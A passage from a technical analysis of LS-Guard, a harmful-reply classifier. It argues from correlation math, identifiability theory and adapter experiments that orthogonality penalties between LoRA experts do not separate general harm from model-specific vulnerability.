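Each entry of HᵢᵀHⱼ is the sum over the batch of one feature of expert i times one feature of expert j. If the features average zero, a zero entry means they are uncorrelated.

*Domain Separation Networks* does not subtract the features' averages before multiplying them, so its penalty can be zero even when two features are perfectly negatively correlated. For example, if the central expert outputs 1 for harmful replies and 0 for harmless ones, and the specific expert outputs the reverse, one of the two numbers is always zero, so every product is zero and so is the penalty. Many networks have features that cannot be negative. For those, the batch penalty reaches zero only if no two features from different parts are ever active on the same example, which is itself a strong dependence unless one of them is always off.

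Subtracting the averages solves this problem, but the two experts' outputs can still be uncorrelated when one determines the other. Let h be −1 if a reply refuses a harmful request, 0 if it changes the subject and 1 if it complies, and assume that all three are equally common. Suppose the central expert outputs h and the specific expert outputs h² − 2/3, which shows whether the reply addresses the request at all. These outputs are uncorrelated, although the second can be calculated from the first.

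| Reply | h | h² − 2/3 | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses | −1 | 1/3 | −1/3 |
| Changes the subject | 0 | −2/3 | 0 |
| Complies | 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

Both features average zero and their products cancel, so the batch penalty is zero even though h determines the specific expert's feature exactly. A LoRA adapter cannot square a number by itself, because it only multiplies its inputs by weights and adds the results. The frozen layers before it can, so the experts' input may already contain both h and its square.

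The batch penalty depends only on averages of products of two features. *Uncovering Meanings of Embeddings via Partial Orthogonality* (Jiang, Aragam and Veitch, 2023) discusses a related condition, in which two vectors need to be orthogonal only after removing the part of each that a set of other vectors accounts for. For random variables, this amounts to zero partial correlation, or second-order independence. It could be useful for a safety classifier, where topic is linked to both harm and a model's tendency to answer. A developer could subtract what topic predicts linearly from each feature, then require only the remainders to be uncorrelated. This condition would still miss the squared feature, because topic does not change the products in the table.

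Even complete independence between the experts would not give them the intended meanings. Let u be +1 if a reply uses explicit wording and −1 if it does not, and let v be +1 if it contains workable instructions and −1 if it does not. Suppose that u and v are independent, that each value is equally likely, and that the severity of harm is y = u + v. The average of uy is 1, the variance of u is 1 and the variance of y is 2, so the correlation between u and y is

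1 / √(1 × 2) ≈ 0.71.

The same holds for v. If the central expert writes u and the specific expert writes v on another axis, all four penalties are zero, even though both features are general signs of harm and neither is specific to a particular subject model. Removing either expert would lower the detection scores, as it did for LS-Guard.

If several features are uncorrelated with each other, the squares of their correlations with one label cannot add up to more than 1. Two such features can therefore each have a correlation of 0.71 with the label, and four can each have a correlation of 0.5. This means the penalty can divide information about harm between the experts, but it does not move all of it into the central one. All four formulas also give the same value when the two experts swap places, so they do not determine which expert is the general one.

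### Right angles depend on the coordinates

So far, orthogonal has meant a zero dot product in the network's own coordinates, which are partly arbitrary. A language model calculates the probability of each next word from the dot product of a vector for the context and a vector for the word. Doubling the first entry of every word vector and halving the first entry of every context vector changes none of these dot products, and so none of the probabilities. But if two differences between word vectors were (1, 1) and (1, −1), which are at right angles, they become (2, 1) and (2, −1), which are about 53 degrees apart.

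*The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) shows that any invertible linear transformation of the word vectors, with a matching change to the context vectors, leaves the model's output probabilities unchanged. The training objective depends only on these probabilities, so it does not determine which directions are orthogonal.

They therefore propose choosing the inner product, the rule that generalizes the dot product, by meaning. They call two concepts causally separable if each can vary freely without the other. One example is the language of a word and whether it refers to a man or a woman, since English and French both have words for kings and queens. A causal inner product is one that makes every pair of causally separable concepts orthogonal. Assuming that such concepts are uncorrelated across words drawn at random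 from the vocabulary, they arrive at the formula

⟨g, g′⟩ = gᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ g′,

where g and g′ are concept directions and Cov(γ) is the covariance matrix of the word vectors, which records how widely they spread in each direction and how their coordinates vary together. If the word vectors in the example had unit variance and uncorrelated coordinates before the change, the variance of the first coordinate is now 4. The inner product of (2, 1) and (2, −1) is then 2 × 2/4 − 1 × 1 = 0, so the right angle is back. The formula is one choice among many, because the condition still leaves one free number per dimension, and Park and colleagues take the simplest option.

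Even with this inner product, it isn't clear that general harm and model-specific vulnerability should be orthogonal. A subject model is vulnerable where it answers harmful requests that it should refuse. Vulnerability in this sense requires a harmful request, so the two concepts can't vary independently.

Inside the network, LS-Guard's penalty depends more directly on an arbitrary choice of coordinates. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, point to the layers that produce queries and keys, the vectors whose dot products control how strongly one piece of text influences another. Doubling a query coordinate and halving the matching key coordinate leaves the network's output unchanged. LS-Guard has adapters on these layers too. If two experts add (1, 1) and (1, −1) to a query, their weight-product penalty is zero before this rescaling and positive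 afterward, although the classifier gives the same answers.

Llama-3-8B encodes word positions by rotating pairs of coordinates. This restricts the possible changes, but Yao and colleagues show that enough freedom remains to alter the angles. LS-Guard's training cannot rescale the frozen weights, but it enforces right angles in whatever coordinates Llama's original training produced. This particular change has no effect in the residual stream, the running total to which the layers add their results, so angles there are less arbitrary.

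Yao and colleagues argue that researchers must show that a classifier's angles are stable across random seeds and training runs before attributing them to anything beyond one run. They accept that the angles are facts about the trained classifier, since it has only one set of weights.

There is also evidence that ordinary right angles carry some meaning. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues, 2024) analyses a simplified model of next-word prediction. It shows that gradient descent, the usual training method, can lead a network to represent independent concepts almost orthogonally, even though the training objective does not require it. The paper also confirms some of the theory's predictions in LLaMA-2. But an argument from the penalty needs the converse, that nearly orthogonal directions represent independent concepts, and the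 paper does not show this. Even random directions are nearly orthogonal in a large space. In 4,096 dimensions, two of them typically have a cosine of about 1/64 in size, which puts them within a degree or so of a right angle.

### What independence penalties would add

A stronger penalty would compare whole distributions instead of averages of products. In the squared-feature example, h = 0 and h² − 2/3 = −2/3 each have probability 1/3. If they were independent, they would occur together with probability 1/9, but they actually do so with probability 1/3.

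Teneggi and Sulam use a test that detects such differences. It uses maximum mean discrepancy to measure the gap between the observed joint distribution and the one that independence would produce. With suitable settings, the gap is zero only under independence. A developer could use the same quantity as a training penalty, but it would have to compare the experts' outputs as whole vectors, because comparing individual coordinates can miss dependence. For example, if u and v are independent and each is +1 or −1 with equal chance, their product uv is independent of u and of v separately but is determined by the two together.

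The table shows which penalties are zero in the examples above, assuming the batch penalty uses mean-centered features. In the third row, the two readings are independent and have mean zero.

| What the two experts do | Weight-product | Flattened-weight | Per-example | Batch | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write the same reading on different axes | 0 | 0 | 0 | positive | positive |
| Write the same vector, one turned by 90° | positive | 0 | 0 | positive | positive |
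| Write different readings on the same axis | positive | 0 | positive | 0 | 0 |
| Write a feature and its square on different axes | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | positive |
| Write two independent signs of general harm on different axes | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the third row, LS-Guard's penalty is positive even though the experts hold different information. The last row shows that independence between the experts does not determine what information each one holds. To determine that, the loss has to use information from outside the two experts, such as which subject model wrote the reply.

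Gholami and colleagues took this approach with image domains. Mutual information, written I(a; b), measures how much knowing a reduces uncertainty about b, and it is zero only if the two are independent. They considered minimizing it between the shared features z_s and the private features z_p, but found this intractable to calculate. Instead they maximized

I(d; z_p) − I(d; z_s),

where d is the domain. Private features should reveal the domain, and shared features should not. A classifier that tries to predict the domain from the features provides the estimate. Such an estimate is only a lower bound, because a classifier can fail to find information that is there.

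Their method was more accurate than a version of Domain Separation Networks with several private encoders. After training on labelled house numbers, for example, it classified 70.0% of one set of handwritten digits correctly, while the other method classified 58.1% correctly. They also changed other parts of the design, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of this term.

In a safety classifier, d would be the subject model, and both halves of the term would cause problems. In the data of Li and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B gave unsafe replies to 8% of harmful requests and Qwen3-32B to 38%. If a sample contains equal numbers of replies from each model, an unsafe reply comes from Qwen with probability 38/46, or 83%. Any shared feature that recognizes unsafe replies therefore also gives information about the subject model, and forcing I(d; z_s) to zero would make the central expert worse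 at recognizing unsafe replies. A developer could avoid this by comparing only replies with the same safety label. The private half is harder to fix. A specific expert that recognized only Gemma's phrasing would maximize I(d; z_p) without containing anything about the requests that Gemma wrongly answers.

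## What identifiability theory guarantees

Even full independence between two experts does not determine which features each one holds. Researchers who study learned representations treat this as a question of identifiability. A model is identifiable if the data and the stated assumptions allow only one solution, up to harmless changes such as reordering or rescaling the features. Xi and Bloem-Reddy (2023), in *Indeterminacy in Generative Models*, describe the opposite case, indeterminacy, in which no amount of the same kind of data would determine the hidden values behind the observations. Only different assumptions or a different kind of data can help.

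Several theorems cover the setting LS-Guard's design assumes, in which multiple sources share some features and each also has features of its own.

### The rotation problem

Let u and v be independent features with mean zero and variance 1. Suppose that u measures general harm and v measures something specific to one subject model. Rotating the pair by an angle θ gives two new features:

a = u cos θ + v sin θ

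b = −u sin θ + v cos θ.

Each new feature has variance cos²θ + sin²θ = 1. Their covariance is −cos θ sin θ + sin θ cos θ = 0, so they are uncorrelated at every angle. At 45 degrees, a is (u + v)/√2 and b is (v − u)/√2, and each gets half its variance from harm and half from the model-specific feature. If the central expert encodes a on one axis and the specific expert encodes b on another, all four penalties from the previous section are zero, as they are when the experts encode u and v.

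The labels do not identify the intended split either. Suppose the correct classification depends only on u. Since u = (a − b)/√2, a classifier that combines both experts recovers u exactly, and its detection scores are the same at every angle. The splits do differ when an expert is removed. With the intended split, the classifier can do without the specific expert because v is irrelevant to the label, whereas with the rotated split, removing either expert lowers the scores. A drop in the scores can therefore occur even when each expert holds a blend of u and v.

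Xi and Bloem-Reddy suggest judging an indeterminacy by its effect on the task. A task has a definite answer if every solution that fits the data equally well gives the same answer. Solutions that differ only by a rotation give the same answer to "Is this reply harmful?" but can give different answers to "Which expert holds general harm?"

If u and v are Gaussian (bell-shaped), a and b are independent as well as uncorrelated, so even an independence penalty could not rule out the rotation. This is a well-known weakness of factor analysis, a classical method for explaining data by a few hidden variables. An independence penalty can rule out the rotation for other distributions. For example, if u and v are each +1 or −1 with equal chance, then at 45 degrees a is √2, 0 or −√2, and b is zero exactly when a is not. The two are still uncorrelated, but they are not independent, because knowing a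 gives information about b.

Independent component analysis (ICA) assumes that the data are a linear mixture of independent, non-Gaussian sources. As Xi and Bloem-Reddy recount, Comon proved in 1994 that under this assumption the sources can be identified except for their order and scale.

### An impossibility theorem

The argument for ICA depends on linearity, and neural networks are not linear. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) proves that for any two or more independent hidden features z with a probability density, there are infinitely many one-to-one functions f such that f(z) has the same distribution as z, but every output of f depends on every input almost everywhere.

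One way to build such a function is to stretch each feature until it is Gaussian, rotate, and then undo the stretching. For two independent features spread evenly between 0 and 1, stretching moves the point (0.9, 0.5) to (1.28, 0), rotating by 45 degrees as above moves it to (0.91, −0.91), and undoing the stretching moves it to (0.82, 0.18). Doing this to every point gives two new coordinates that are also independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1, but each one mixes both original features.

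A data set generated from z could therefore equally well have come from f(z), with the second step adjusted to match. No method can determine from the data alone which is right. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) explains that a representation that separates the features of one must entangle those of the other.

The theorem covers methods that use no labels, on arbitrary data. The structure of real data, or the inductive biases of a particular network, may still favour the right solution. LS-Guard also uses harm labels and a record of which subject model wrote each reply. Locatello and colleagues describe this sort of grouping information as a promising form of weak supervision. The theorem therefore leaves open whether LS-Guard's experts separate shared from model-specific features, but it undermines the idea that independence, let alone orthogonality,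 could be the reason if they do.

Locatello and colleagues also tested six methods that add a term to the loss intended to encourage independent features. They trained more than 12,000 models on seven image data sets with known factors, using six penalty strengths and 50 random seeds for each method. On average, the choice of method explained 37% of the variance in the separation scores, and method and strength together explained 59%. The random seed accounted for the rest. In many cases, a run with a good seed and a poor penalty strength scored higher than one with a bad seed and a good strength.

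One of the six methods, DIP-VAE-I, directly penalizes correlations between features, much as the batch penalty does. It kept those correlations low, but the separation scores of all six methods overlapped heavily and no method was consistently best. Locatello and colleagues also found no reliable way to identify the good runs without labels for the true factors. This is a problem for a safety classifier, because nobody has labels, independent of the experts' training data, for what a given model is vulnerable to.

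### Linear mixtures with shared and individual sources

The positive results mostly rely on several views, meaning several measurements of the same thing. If two microphones record one speaker, each recording is a view that contains the voice and some noise. For a safety classifier, the obvious views are different subject models' replies to the same request.

Pandeva and Forré (2022), in *Multi-View Independent Component Analysis with Shared and Individual Sources*, extend ICA to this setting. Their model of view d is

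x_d = A_d(s̃_d + ε_d),

where s̃_d lists the sources shared by all views followed by those of view d alone, ε_d is Gaussian noise and A_d is an unknown mixing matrix. They assume that all the sources are independent and non-Gaussian, and that no column of A_d is redundant. With two or more views, the data then determine each mixing matrix up to the order and sign of its columns. They also determine the distributions of the sources and even how many of them are shared.

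In simulations with two views, 100 sources and 1,000 samples, Pandeva and Forré varied the number of shared sources from 10 to 100 and gave every method the correct number. Their method recovered the mixing more accurately than five existing methods at every number tested.

The second view makes it possible to distinguish shared sources from individual ones. With only one view, ICA could still recover sources in the noise-free case, but neither the sources themselves nor their orthogonality would indicate which of them also occur in other views.

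Another linear method, joint and individual variation explained (JIVE), does use orthogonality to make the split unique. It divides the data from each view into a joint part, an individual part and noise, and requires the joint and individual patterns to be orthogonal across samples. This constraint is closer to the batch penalty, which also compares patterns across samples, than to LS-Guard's penalty on weights.

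Suppose there is no noise, one view contains every combination of the patterns g and p, and a second view contains every combination of g and q. If none of the three patterns is a combination of the other two, the views have only g in common, so g is the joint part. The individual part of the first view could be p, p + g or p − 3g, because each gives the same set of combinations when paired with g. Requiring the individual part to be orthogonal to g leaves one choice, up to scale, which is p minus its projection onto g.

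Orthogonality does give a unique split in JIVE's setting, because JIVE defines "individual" as whatever remains after the joint part is removed. If the process that produced the variation specific to the first view is correlated with g, JIVE returns that remainder rather than the process itself, so a name such as "vulnerability" may not fit the individual part.

### Matching pairs through nonlinear mixing

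A stronger theorem covers nonlinear mixtures. Lyu, Fu and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Latent Correlation-Based Multiview Learning and Self-Supervision*, model two views as

x₁ = g₁(z, c₁) and x₂ = g₂(z, c₂),

where z is the shared part and c₁ and c₂ are the private parts. The functions g₁ and g₂ are unknown and may differ, but they must be smooth and invertible, so that each view contains complete information about its own z and c. The parts z, c₁ and c₂ must be independent of one another.

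Their method trains one network per view. Each network outputs a shared block and a private block, and training maximizes the correlation between the two shared blocks over pairs with the same z. The networks must also be invertible, which in practice means adding a term that rewards reconstructing each input from its shared and private blocks.

With unlimited data, the shared block is then an invertible function of z and does not depend on c₁ or c₂. The main idea of the proof is that, at the optimum, the two shared blocks agree on every pair. If c₁ changes while z and c₂ stay the same, the second view and its shared block do not change. The first view's shared block therefore cannot change either, so it depends on z alone. Invertibility and the right block sizes keep the network from discarding part of z.

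This result holds whether or not training also forces the shared and private blocks to be independent, because the matching recovers the shared part. The only ingredient LS-Guard has in common with this method is a penalty that keeps the blocks apart, and that penalty is not needed to recover the shared part.

The private part does need such a penalty, because without one the private block could hold c₁ + z. The network would still be invertible, since one can read z from the shared block and subtract it. Requiring the blocks to be uncorrelated would rule out c₁ + z, but it would still allow c₁ + z² if z is symmetric around zero, just as the batch penalty misses a squared feature. Lyu and colleagues therefore require statistical independence, and prove that the private block is then an invertible function of c₁ alone.

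To enforce this, they train two more networks to turn the shared and private blocks into single numbers that correlate as strongly as possible, while training the main networks to keep that correlation small. For c₁ + z², one of the added networks could learn to square z. If z and c₁ are standard Gaussians, the correlation would then rise from 0 to 0.82, exposing the leak.

Lyu and colleagues tried the method on images of car models, with low camera elevations in one view and high ones in the other. The type of car was shared, and the horizontal viewing angle was private. They combined the shared block of one image with the private block of another and decoded the result. With the independence term, the decoded image showed the first car from the second car's angle. Without it, the private block sometimes contained information about the type of car or the elevation. As with Domain Separation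 Networks, the evidence consists of example images.

The guarantee is weaker with finite data. Lyu and colleagues bound how strongly the learned shared block can still depend on the private part. For suitable networks, the bound shrinks in inverse proportion to the cube root of the number of pairs, so reducing it tenfold takes a thousand times as many pairs. The bound also includes a term for how well the chosen network can approximate the true solution, and more data will not reduce that term.

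The theorem also assumes that the developer knows the sizes of z and the private parts. Karakasis and Saad (2026) point out in *From Common Information to Canonical Correlation Analysis and Beyond* that when these sizes are unknown, common information can end up in both private blocks unnoticed, because the independence term compares the two blocks within each view but never compares private blocks across views. LS-Guard's penalty does compare the specific experts with each other, but only in where they write. Its experts all have rank 16, which is not an estimate of how many features the subject models share.

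### When the private part depends on the shared part

Independence between z and the private parts is a demanding assumption. The tutorial by Karakasis and Saad, which the journal accepted in October 2026, sets Lyu and colleagues' theorem beside a result by Karakasis and Sidiropoulos that relaxes it. Here each private part may depend on z, as long as the private parts are independent of one another once z is known:

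p(z, c₁, …, c_K) = p(z) p(c₁ | z) ⋯ p(c_K | z).

Training searches for a code that can be computed from any single view, is the same for all views, and reconstructs the views as accurately as possible. Requiring agreement keeps private information out of the code, and requiring reconstruction prevents a trivial code, such as the same number for every sample.

For the code to capture all of z, every view must contain enough information to determine z, though not necessarily its own private part. Any two different values of z must also produce different averages in at least one view. The code is then an invertible function of z.

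That result recovers only the common part. Of the two guarantees that Karakasis and Saad compare, only the one from Lyu and colleagues extends to the private parts, and it requires full independence. The tutorial also discusses a variational model with a private variable for each view. This model fits hidden variables by maximizing a lower bound on the likelihood of the data, but fitting it has no theoretical guarantee of separating the common part from the private ones. The model could even reconstruct each view from its private variable without using the common one.

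Conditional independence alone does not identify the private part. Suppose c₁ and c₂ are independent given z. Then c₁ + z and c₂ are also independent given z, because adding z only shifts c₁ by a constant when z is fixed. A mixing function that first subtracts z would generate the same data from c₁ + z as the original function does from c₁. By the same reasoning, c₁, c₁ + z and c₁ − 0.2z all fit the data equally well as candidates for the private part. Requiring independence from z can select one candidate, but it will be the right one only if the true private part is independent of z.

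### Six replies to the same request

Liang and Liao's profiling data nearly meet the requirements of these theorems, since all six subject models answer the same requests. A method like that of Lyu and colleagues would train the central expert to represent two replies to the same request in the same way. The data would support such a term, but LS-Guard's loss doesn't include one, so it lacks the main thing needed to recover a shared part.

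Adding the term would expose an ambiguity in the word "shared". Suppose Llama refuses a request for instructions to build a weapon and Qwen provides them. Matching forces the central expert to represent both replies identically, although one is harmless and the other harmful. A feature such as "contains workable instructions" indicates harm in any model's replies, so by Liang and Liao's description it belongs in the central expert. But its value differs between the two replies, so matching would push it into the private blocks.

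Matching recovers what paired replies have in common, which comes mostly from properties of the request, such as its topic, language and harmfulness. The theorem does not guarantee that harmfulness is separated from the other properties, because the shared block may be any invertible function of all of them. Matching would therefore separate features of the request from features of the reply. A developer might well find that useful, but it would not separate general harm from model-specific vulnerability.

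Invertibility is also a problem. If the classifier reads only the reply, almost nothing about the request can be recovered from a one-sentence stock refusal, so neither theorem's conditions hold for such replies. If the classifier also reads the request, the common part is the text of the request, which every view trivially contains. Text is also discrete, whereas Lyu and colleagues assume continuous hidden variables and smooth functions, and Xi and Bloem-Reddy note that their own analysis excludes discrete observations in all but very limited cases.

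Conditional independence holds almost by construction. Each subject model generates its reply without seeing the others', so the replies are independent once the request is fixed. This is true only if z includes the whole request, not just its harmfulness. Otherwise two models' failures will tend to coincide, because models in general refuse some topics much more often than others.

However, if z is the whole request, vulnerability is no longer in the private part, c₁. A given model has a fixed probability of answering a given request. In the notation of Lyu and colleagues, that probability belongs to g₁, the function that turns requests into replies, along with the model's usual style. Only the randomness in generating text is left for c₁, so an expert that isolated c₁ perfectly would capture nothing about the model's weak points.

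Xi and Bloem-Reddy describe another way to reduce indeterminacy that does not need pairs. If the data come from several known environments, an alternative solution has to fit all of them. Take the Gaussian features u and v from the rotation problem, and suppose a second subject model also has a variance of 1 for u but a variance of 4 for v. After a 45-degree rotation, the features are still uncorrelated for the first model, but their covariance for the second is (4 − 1)/2 = 1.5. Requiring zero correlation within each model's data would rule out the rotation.

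LS-Guard would not get this benefit even with a batch penalty for each subject model. The environments help only if the same pair of features has to satisfy the penalty in all of them, and LS-Guard has a separate specific expert for each subject model. If the central expert outputs (u + v)/√2, the second model's specific expert can output 4u − v, which is uncorrelated with that blend in the second model's data. The central expert can therefore keep its blend while each specific expert adapts to it.

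### Vulnerability presupposes harm

Lyu and colleagues defend their independence assumption with examples in which it is plausible. In self-supervised learning, developers often create the views themselves by cropping an image or adding random noise, and the noise is unrelated to what the image shows. But in a safety classifier, the shared and model-specific factors are linked by definition, because a model can only fail on a harmful request.

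Suppose half of all requests are harmful and the subject model wrongly answers 20% of those. Let H be 1 for a harmful request and 0 otherwise, and let F be 1 if the model fails and 0 otherwise. Failures make up 10% of all requests. The average of HF is 0.1, since every failure involves a harmful request, so the covariance is 0.1 − 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. The standard deviations are 0.5 for H and 0.3 for F, which gives a correlation of

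0.05 / (0.5 × 0.3) ≈ 0.33.

If a penalty forces the specific expert's feature to be uncorrelated with H, the expert cannot output F. The closest it can get by linear adjustment is to subtract the part of F that H predicts. The slope of that prediction is the covariance divided by the variance of H, 0.05 / 0.25 = 0.2. With both variables centred, the new feature is

R = (F − 0.1) − 0.2(H − 0.5) = F − 0.2H.

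| Request | Share of all requests | H | F | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Harmful, model refuses | 40% | 1 | 0 | −0.2 |
| Harmful, model answers | 10% | 1 | 1 | 0.8 |

R measures how much worse the model did than one would expect from the harmfulness of the request. If H were the joint pattern, R would be the remainder, which JIVE terminology calls individual. A harmless question scores higher on R than a harmful request that the model correctly refused, although neither involves a failure. An operator who read R as a vulnerability score would therefore rank the harmless question as the greater vulnerability.

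Removing the correlation also makes leakage worse in this example. Guessing "harmful" whenever F = 1 is right 60% of the time. With R, guessing "harmful" whenever R is below −0.1 is right 90% of the time, and guessing "harmful" whenever R is nonzero is always right. The adjustment has made H fully recoverable from a feature that was supposed to be free of it. A standard linear probe would miss this, because the correlation is zero.

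Making a feature fully independent of H would avoid the leak, but the feature would then carry no information. The table has only one kind of harmless request, so any feature computed from H and F takes a single value on all harmless requests. To be independent of H, it must take that same value on harmful requests too, which makes it a constant. A network could add random noise to make the feature vary, but the noise would not describe the subject model.

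The same link between harm and failure violates the assumption that different models' private parts are independent of each other. Suppose a second model also fails on 20% of harmful requests, and that the two models' failures are independent among harmful requests. Both then fail on 4% of harmful requests, or 2% of all requests, compared with 1% if their failures were independent overall. Their failures have a correlation of 0.01 / 0.09, or about 0.11, only because neither model can fail on a harmless request. The failures are still independent conditional on harm, but as shown above, conditional independence does not identify the private part.

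A developer can avoid the conflict by studying vulnerability among harmful requests only. H is then always 1, so nothing has to be subtracted from F, and the question becomes which harmful requests this model answers. Those requests still vary in severity and topic, however, and a model may well fail more often on the milder ones. If it does, a specific expert that had correctly learned the model's weak points would overlap with general knowledge of harm, and a penalty on that overlap would push the expert away from the right answer.

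## Training experiments that impose orthogonality

The algebra and the identifiability theorems do not rule out that training could still find the intended split, for instance because the data happen to favour it. Experiments that imposed orthogonality on language models, image generators and image classifiers show what it tends to change in practice, although none of these systems was a safety classifier like LS-Guard.

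### A penalty on the experts' weights

*Geometric Regularization in MoEs* (Kim, 2026) tested a normalized form of the flattened-weight penalty on a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer of such a model has several sub-networks, called experts, and a router that selects a few of them for each piece of text. Kim's model had about 130 million parameters and six layers, each with eight experts, two of them active at a time. Kim trained it on short stories at seven penalty strengths and measured the overlap between the experts' weights and between their outputs. Overlap here is the average squared cosine, which is 1 for parallel vectors and 0 for orthogonal ones. The table gives results for five of the seven strengths.

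| Penalty strength | Weight overlap | Change from no penalty | Output overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00054 | | 0.572 |
| 0.001 | 0.00075 | +39% | 0.581 |
| 0.01 | 0.00116 | +114% | 0.577 |
| 0.1 | 0.00204 | +276% | 0.593 |
| 0.2 | 0.00278 | +412% | 0.564 |

The penalty increased the overlap it was meant to reduce. Kim suggests that the penalty interferes with normal training. But it is odd that the overlap grew steadily with the penalty's strength, so a replication should also rule out a coding error.

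The increase is tiny when expressed as an angle. The experts' weights were about 88.7 degrees apart without the penalty and 87.0 degrees apart at the highest strength, so they were nearly orthogonal throughout. Their outputs stayed only about 41 degrees apart. Experts with nearly orthogonal weights can therefore still produce similar outputs. A penalty on flattened weights allows this even for linear experts, and the nonlinear steps in Kim's experts can change the angles further.

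Kim also found no significant correlation between weight overlap and output overlap (r = −0.293, p = 0.523) and concluded that the two are largely independent. Seven data points are too few to establish that. The 95% confidence interval runs from −0.857 to 0.590, so there could be a strong relationship in either direction. The weights also varied by less than two degrees, so the experiment can't show what happens when a penalty separates experts that initially overlap heavily, as Liang and Liao report LS-Guard's do.

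LS-Guard's penalty is also stronger. When it reaches zero, the experts' outputs are orthogonal for every input, so Kim's gap between weights and outputs could not occur inside an adapted layer. Later layers could still recombine the two signals.

Kim found no reliable benefit for the model's predictions either. Perplexity, which measures error in predicting the next word, rose from 5.94 to 6.00 on the stories, and its standard deviation over five seeds rose from 0.08 to 0.32. On a larger collection of Wikipedia text, perplexity fell from 3.76 to 3.73. On a small news corpus, it varied by about 1 between seeds, more than the apparent effect of the penalty.

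### A penalty on the experts' outputs

Kim proposes penalizing outputs instead of weights. *Collaboration through Diversity and Specialization via Orthogonality for Improved LoRA-based MoE* (Qiao and Mahdavi, 2026) applies such a penalty to LoRA experts that share one matrix A and have separate matrices B. The penalty is the average squared cosine between the experts' outputs for the same input, so shrinking the outputs does not reduce it.

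One experiment trained Qwen2.5-7B on eight question-answering tasks, with eight experts per adapted matrix and two active at a time. Over three seeds, an orthogonality penalty raised average accuracy from 87.69% to 88.20%. It also reduced the overlap between the active experts on all eight tasks, by 4.9% to 17.3%. This is better evidence for orthogonality than Kim's, because the penalty reduced overlap as intended and accuracy also improved.

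However, the experts' outputs became only slightly more orthogonal. The change was largest on CommonsenseQA, where the typical angle between two active experts' outputs rose from about 77.7 to 78.8 degrees, and accuracy rose by only 0.19 points. It was smallest on BoolQ, where accuracy rose by 0.77 points. Scores on single tasks are noisy, but these results aren't evidence that more orthogonality improves accuracy.

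Qiao and Mahdavi also tested a different regularizer by itself. It encourages the shared matrix A to keep responding to varied directions in the input and does not compare experts with one another. Average accuracy rose by 0.45 points, nearly as much as the 0.51 points from the orthogonality penalty. A gain of this size is therefore weak evidence that the experts perform different functions.

The output penalty has a clearer benefit for mixing. Qiao and Mahdavi prove that if the experts' outputs for an input are close enough to orthogonal, and none is too small, any change in the mixing weights changes the combined output. In their tests, shifting 0.05 of the weight from one active expert to the other typically changed the output 0.5% to 10.4% more with the penalty than without it, depending on the task. This helps a router choose between experts, but the experts it can distinguish don't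 necessarily correspond to meaningful tasks.

Qiao and Mahdavi also give an example in which two orthogonal experts have the same effect. Suppose a classifier gives one score to "harmful" and one to "harmless", both starting at zero, and its probabilities depend only on the difference between them. One expert adds (1, 0), which raises the harmful score by 1. Another adds (0, −1), which lowers the harmless score by 1. These vectors are orthogonal, but each one raises the probability of "harmful" from 50% to about 73%, and so does any weighted average of them. The two experts would therefore get the same result on any detection score. They conclude that establishing task-specific functions requires evaluating more than output separation.

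### Merging adapters with less interference

People often train adapters separately and then merge them by adding their changes to the same network, but one adapter can then disrupt what another does. The most common argument for orthogonal adapters is that they avoid this interference, and *LoRI* (Zhang, You and colleagues, 2025) provides some support for it.

LoRI makes adapters nearly orthogonal without a penalty. It gives each task its own frozen random matrix A and trains only B. Random directions in a large space are nearly orthogonal, so the subspaces that the adapters read from are too.

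The table compares ordinary LoRA with the version of LoRI that trains all of B. Each cell gives the score of that task's adapter alone, then the score after merging it with the other three adapters. The safety score is the percentage of harmful requests that the model refuses.

| Task | LoRA, Llama-3-8B | LoRI, Llama-3-8B | LoRA, Mistral-7B | LoRI, Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language understanding | 87.1 → 85.0 | 87.3 → 83.2 | 86.9 → 82.5 | 87.1 → 79.3 |
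| Mathematics | 64.4 → 57.8 | 63.2 → 55.8 | 57.8 → 52.4 | 58.0 → 52.4 |
| Code (ten attempts) | 50.8 → 22.3 | 63.2 → 62.2 | 45.3 → 44.1 | 45.1 → 45.5 |
| Safety | 91.6 → 84.4 | 92.8 → 86.6 | 91.9 → 75.6 | 94.7 → 83.8 |

The clearest benefit is for code on Llama-3-8B, where merging lowers LoRA's score by 28.5 points and LoRI's by only 1. On Mistral-7B, merging barely affects either method's code score. On both models, merging reduces safety less with LoRI than with LoRA, but it reduces language understanding more, and LoRI does no better on mathematics. Orthogonality may well reduce interference, but the benefit depends on the task and the model. The comparison also changes two things, since LoRI both freezes A and gives each task a different A. Using the same frozen A for every task would separate these effects.

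Even where interference falls, LoRI's orthogonality cannot reflect what the tasks have in common or how they differ, because it exists before training begins. Swapping the random matrices between the safety and mathematics tasks would have left the subspaces just as orthogonal. And because a random A works about as well as a trained one on most of these tasks, nearly orthogonal subspaces can evidently each supply the information a task needs.

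Zhang and colleagues tested more directly whether orthogonality separates meaning, using image generation. They trained one adapter for each of 30 visual concepts and merged all 435 possible pairs. They generated four images per pair with each merging method, for a total of 1,740 images per method. One method added the adapters' outputs. The orthogonal method randomly assigned each output coordinate to at most one of the two adapters, so the dot product of their outputs was always zero.

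Setting coordinates to zero can itself change an image, so Zhang and colleagues included a control that set a random half of each adapter's coordinates to zero but still let the two adapters use the same ones. Five people compared the images and chose which better represented both concepts. By majority vote, they preferred the orthogonal version to the control in 52.7% of cases and the control in 47.3%. They preferred simple addition to the orthogonal version in 81.3% of cases.

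The 1,740 votes were not independent, because each pair of concepts contributed four images and the same five people judged them all. Even if the votes had been independent, chance would produce a split at least as uneven as 52.7 to 47.3 about one time in forty. The orthogonal images also scored slightly higher on automatic measures of image quality, which could explain a small preference without any better separation of the concepts.

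Redundancy is a likely reason for the weak effect. A single adapter's concept remained recognizable even when Zhang and colleagues dropped 90% of its output coordinates, although image quality suffered. If a small random subset of coordinates can convey a concept, restricting an adapter to some of them does little to change what it conveys.

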